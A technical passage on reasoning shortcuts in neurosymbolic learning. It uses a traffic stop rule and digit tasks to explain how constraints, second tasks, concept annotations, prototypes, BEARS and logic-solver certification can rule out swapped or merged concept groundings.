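Of the 36 pairs of outputs considered earlier for the stop rule, 34 are wrong and have a distinguishing combination. Starting with no data, the greedy method picks the empty road first, because it rules out 27 of them. The lone pedestrian then rules out four more, and the lone red light rules out the last three. All three scenes are needed, because each is the only distinguishing combination for some wrong pair. A crew that already has empty roads, lone red lights and pedestrians at red lights needs to collect only the lone pedestrian.

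If the missing scene is a pedestrian stepping in front of a car with no red light in view, it may be dangerous to film. A crew could stage it on a closed track, but if every pedestrian without a red light appears on that track, the network can learn to recognise the track instead of the pedestrian. The crew should therefore also film the track when it is empty and when it has a red light.

### Forbidding red and green together

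The BDD-OIA rules forbid a light from being red and green at once, and this constraint can sometimes remove the swap of pedestrians and red lights. To see when, add it to the stop rule with a third concept, "green light", while the label still depends only on red lights and pedestrians. A forbidden combination has no label, so probability that the extractor gives to it counts towards neither stop nor go. (An implementation that rescales the permitted combinations to sum to 1 loses this effect. An extractor could put 0.999 on a forbidden combination and 0.001 on a permitted one with the right label, and still get a perfect score.)

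The table shows the swap with two versions of the green output.

| True (red, green, pedestrian) | Correct label | Swap, green output works | Swap, green output silent near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | go | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (0,1,0) | go | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) |
| (1,0,0) | stop | (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) |
| (0,0,1) | stop | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,0,1) | stop | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
| (0,1,1) | stop | **(1,1,0), forbidden** | (1,0,0) |

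If the green output works, the swap fails only on scenes with a pedestrian at a green light, so the constraint rules out the swap only if the data contain such a scene. The constraint changes nothing in the town where people cross only at red lights.

The last column shows how the shortcut can return even under full coverage. If the green output switches off whenever a pedestrian is in view, the extractor never reports both colours and gets every label right. Training even pushes a swapped network towards this solution. Let $r$, $g$ and $q$ be its outputs for red light, green light and pedestrian. The probability of a permitted stop is

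$$(1-g)\big[1-(1-r)(1-q)\big] + g(1-r)q$$

Suppose that for a pedestrian at a green light the outputs are $r = 0.95$, $g = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$. A small decrease in $g$ raises this probability by 0.95 times the decrease, while a small increase in $q$ raises it by only 0.05 times the increase. Changing $r$ has no effect. The next update therefore mostly lowers the green output and leaves the swap in place.

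The green output could also stay off in every scene, because no label depends on it. Engineers can prevent this with a rule that gives different labels to an empty road with a green light and an empty road with no light. The output must then fire for green lights on empty roads, but it could still stay off when a pedestrian is present. To make it fire in those scenes too, engineers need either an output that responds only to the traffic light or some frames of pedestrians at green lights with the light annotated.

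Even with a green output that always works, the constraint detects some mergers but not others. If "red light" fires for both red lights and pedestrians, a pedestrian at a green light again produces a forbidden combination. If "pedestrian" fires for both instead, the extractor never breaks the constraint. In the ambulance example, this second error is less dangerous, because the ambulance would wait at an empty red light but never drive at a person.

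### A second task on the same scenes

Adding a second task only requires giving the existing scenes a second label that depends on the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that training on several tasks with the same distribution of concepts is equivalent to training on one task that joins their rules with "and". A remapping remains possible only if it gives the right label for every task, so its distinguishing combinations are the union of those for each task.

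They tested this with the digit pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3), using networks that read each digit separately. As shown earlier, the sums leave one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1. The products allow 20 groundings. Because 1 × 3 = 3, the network must read the digits 1 and 3 as 1 and 3 in either order, and because 0 × 1 = 0, it must then read 0 as 0. The digit 2 appears only in 0 × 2 = 0, so the network can read it as any digit. Only the intended grounding satisfies both the sums and the products. The table gives the concept F1 scores out of 100. The grounding counts are derived from the equations, not taken from the paper.

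| Training labels | Groundings that fit | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sums | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| products | 20 | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| both | 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The two scores near 75 for products fit the equations, since a network that reads only 0, 1 and 3 correctly has three of the four digits right. When trained with both labels on the same three pairs of digits, all three methods learned nearly perfect concepts.

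The same repair works on the stop rule if each frame also has a label for what an ambulance should do in an emergency, which is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. Footage without lone pedestrians left five of the family's 36 pairs. With the emergency label, only the intended pair remains, even though the footage still has no lone pedestrians. A red light on an empty crossing now shows that the "pedestrian" output must not fire for red lights, and a pedestrian at a red light shows that it must fire for pedestrians. However, the emergency label is equivalent to a pedestrian annotation. Useful second tasks with labels that are already recorded are harder to find.

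### Annotating concepts

An annotation gives a concept's true value in an image, so it rules out every remapping that gets that value wrong in that image. In Marconato and colleagues' counting result for annotations, a remapping has to match the annotations only on the annotated combinations. Annotating one combination doesn't restrict how a free extractor maps the others. The table shows how many remappings a free extractor can still use under the stop rule with full coverage.

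| Added to the stop and go labels | Remappings that fit |
|---|---|
| nothing | 27 |
| both concepts annotated for one kind of stop scene | 9 |
| both concepts annotated for two kinds of stop scene | 3 |
| both concepts annotated for all three kinds of stop scene | 1 |
| only "pedestrian" annotated, in all scenes | 4 |
| emergency labels in all scenes | 4 |
| a requirement that different combinations get different outputs | 6 |

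With twenty yes/no concepts and only two labels, a free extractor may need annotations for nearly all of the roughly one million combinations. A factorised extractor might need only two annotated images, one with none of the concepts and one with all of them, because these give each output an example of both its values. If no single scene can show all the concepts, the factorised extractor needs a few more images.

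The last row of the table describes *reconstruction*, which trains the network to recreate the image from its concepts and a separate description of style. If style and concepts stay separate, the network can't give two different combinations the same output. Reconstruction then rules out all mergers but no swaps. On the even-and-odd digit task, it reduces the 36 groundings to two, the intended one and one that swaps even and odd digits. In the 2023 experiments, reconstruction alone left concept F1 at or below 0.1 for all three methods.

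Annotations that should be enough in theory can also fail in training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report an experiment on the even-and-odd task in which every 4 and every 9 was annotated. These digits lie in different chains of the digit graph, so together with the sums they determine all ten digits. Concept F1 was only 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 0.2 for logic tensor networks and 21.5 for the semantic loss. A network that read only the two annotated digits correctly would score about 20, so DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks had not learned even those two.

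Scores rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for logic tensor networks with an added entropy term, which rewards a network for using all ten digits about equally often. The term probably helped training move away from groundings that use only a few digits. It would push a network to predict naturally rare concepts, such as lone pedestrians, too often.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes are meant to make a few annotations go further. A network turns each image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. The prototype $v_c$ of a concept value $c$ is the average vector of its annotated images, and the probability of the value depends on how close a new image is to it:

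$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - v_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - v_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

The network still trains on the final labels, but the update now depends on what the image resembles. In the paper's example, an image of a dog lies closest to the dog prototype. The error signal is about 2.0 for dog, 0.3 for cat, 0.25 for duck and 0.0005 for shark, whereas an ordinary network with the same rule would get about 1.0 for all four.

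Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that annotating one image per concept value rules out as many shortcuts as annotating that value in every image. The proof assumes *separability*, which means that all images with the same concept value lie nearest to the same prototype and that different values have different prototypes. A prototype may still have the wrong name, but one annotated image per value is enough to correct it.

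Using prototypes assumes that pedestrians at green lights lie near the same prototype as pedestrians at red lights. This is close to assuming that the network recognizes each concept separately, which is much of the difficulty. If every annotated pedestrian stands at a red light, the prototype could come to represent a crossing with a red light. It therefore seems sensible to choose annotated images that show each concept alongside a variety of others.

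Prototypes also worked on the even-and-odd digits with methods other than DeepProbLog. The semantic loss reached a concept F1 of 0.98 out of 1, and logic tensor networks reached 0.95. Ordinary networks first trained on the same images (one per digit) and more than 150 altered copies reached only 0.39 to 0.55. The advantage nearly disappeared on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, where DeepProbLog scored 0.94 with prototypes and 0.91 with this pretraining. Prototypes also need an example of every value. On Kand-Logic, the score fell to 0.65 with one value left unannotated and to 0.42 with two.

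Galván-López and colleagues combine prototypes with a search over the combinations that fit each label. Their method, Soft-PNet, first stores a collection of valid combinations. For each training image it keeps several candidates $c^{(j)}$ with the correct label and weights them by how well they match the prototypes:

$$w^{(j)} \propto p(c^{(j)} \mid x)^{1/\gamma}$$

A small $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on the best match. The method adds up the weights for each concept value and trains the network towards these totals, while a random search generates other candidates with the same label. For a sum of 10, the pairs (2,8) and (1,9) both qualify, but (2,8) gets most of the weight if the images resemble the annotated 2 and 8. The method uses the rule only to determine the candidates, so engineers don't have to design a new differentiable loss for each task.

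Soft-PNet read 96% of digits correctly on the even-and-odd task, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. Prototypes with the semantic loss scored 85%, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for that method. Soft-PNet's lead may therefore come from how the researchers reran it. On Kand-Logic the two were about equal, at 90% and 91%. Soft-PNet has no separate proof that it removes shortcuts. When there are too many valid combinations to list, it also depends on the stored collection being representative.

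### Letting disagreement choose the annotations

BEARS, introduced earlier as a way to make networks less overconfident, can also help decide what to annotate. Marconato and colleagues train its networks one after another. Network $t$ maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_t + \gamma_1\, \text{KL}\Big(p_t \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j\Big) + \gamma_2\, H(p_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the usual score for correct labels and $p_t$ is the network's distribution over concepts. The KL term grows as the network's concepts move away from the average of all networks so far, and the entropy $H$ rewards spreading probability across concepts. If one network classifies a pedestrian as a red light and another classifies it as a pedestrian, the average gives each concept a probability of one half. Concepts that the labels determine stay certain, because a network that assigned them differently would get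 labels wrong.

An annotator can then start with the images or concepts with the highest entropy. On a version of the coloured-shapes task, Marconato and colleagues began with DeepProbLog and ten annotated red squares. After 50 more annotations chosen with BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random or by the uncertainty of a single network, which is usually confident even when it is wrong.

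In theory, BEARS may need as many networks as there are groundings that fit the data. The researchers used five to ten, so the networks may all have missed the same alternative grounding, and their agreement doesn't prove that a concept is correct.

BEARS also rewards disagreement between its networks only on training images. In the town without lone pedestrians, the networks can disagree about whether a pedestrian is present at a red light, which would flag the pedestrian concept for annotation. But the annotated frames would all show red lights, so they could not rule out an output that activates only when a pedestrian and a red light appear together.

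### Checking a task before training

Bortolotti and colleagues used their counter, countrss, to count remappings for rules on three bits. With full coverage, they counted 6 if the label is the "and" of the bits and 24 if it is their XOR. With a single training example, they counted 192 for XOR. For "and", they counted 48 if the example's label is 1 and 336 if it is 0.

They describe these as numbers of shortcuts, but the numbers evidently include the intended grounding. All five numbers match exactly if each output reads a different bit and copies it, flips it or replaces it with either constant, which allows 6 × 4³ = 384 remappings. The "and" rule then has five shortcuts, all reorderings of the bits. This family leaves out remappings that merge outputs or have two outputs read the same bit, so a low count doesn't rule out those errors.

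The certification procedure of Takemura and colleagues first confirms that the intended mapping satisfies every constraint. It then excludes that mapping and uses a logic solver to search for another that does. If the solver proves that none exists, the task is free of shortcuts within the class of mappings searched. Counting the shortcuts is harder than deciding whether one exists (it is #P-complete). Finding the smallest set of annotations that removes them all is NP-hard when the annotations must come from a fixed list. Takemura and colleagues prove this by a reduction from set cover, which is equivalent to the hitting set problem above.

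A quicker check is to test only whether exchanging two concept values breaks some constraint. Takemura and colleagues prove that every task without shortcuts passes this check, but some tasks with shortcuts pass too. Their example with remainders modulo 3 passes and still has two shortcuts, which rotate all three values. Each rotation changes the value assigned to every digit, so annotating a single digit rules out both. When the constraints fall into unconnected groups, each group that still allows more than one reading needs its own annotation.

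If $k$ shortcuts remain and there are $r$ concept values, identifying the intended mapping takes at least $\log_r(k+1)$ annotations. Annotating every output on which the remaining mappings disagree is always enough.

For the even-and-odd digits, the program finds 35 shortcuts. Including the intended grounding, the total is 36, which matches the earlier hand count but not the published figure of 49. Two annotations remove all 35 shortcuts, whereas for the driving rules of BDD-OIA the repair procedure had to fix all 21 outputs.

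The procedure usually considers only one-to-one mappings, which can give false reassurance. With this restriction, the program finds no shortcuts in MNAdd-Half, but it finds two when different digits may share an output. Ruling out one-to-one shortcuts is useful only if something else in training keeps concepts from merging.

### When nobody knows the support

These checks require a list of the concept combinations in the data, and nobody has a complete one for ordinary footage, but an incomplete list can still be enough to show that no shortcuts exist. If the combinations known to occur rule out every shortcut, further combinations can't add any. Takemura and colleagues use this argument to justify testing small sets of constraints instead of full data sets. But if the check finds a shortcut, the data may still contain an unlisted combination that rules it out.

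An annotator can confirm some combinations from the labels alone, because under the stop rule every go frame must show an empty road. In the family of 36 pairs, the annotator then only has to find one stop frame with just a pedestrian and one with just a red light to show that the swap is the only remaining shortcut.

The rarer the scene, the longer the search takes. In the earlier data set of 10,000 frames, 20 of the 3,020 stop frames showed a lone pedestrian. An annotator who looked through the stop frames in random order would need to check about 144 on average to find the first one, and about 420 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The annotator also has to record everything on the road. If annotators note only one reason for stopping, as they sometimes did in BDD-OIA, a frame with both a pedestrian and a red light can be mistaken for one with a lone pedestrian, and the certificate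 would be based on a scene that the data don't contain.

If 420 frames show no lone pedestrian, the scene may still occur among the stop frames, but probably in less than 1% of them. A scene that rare may be little better for training than a missing one, so the crew should film it either way.
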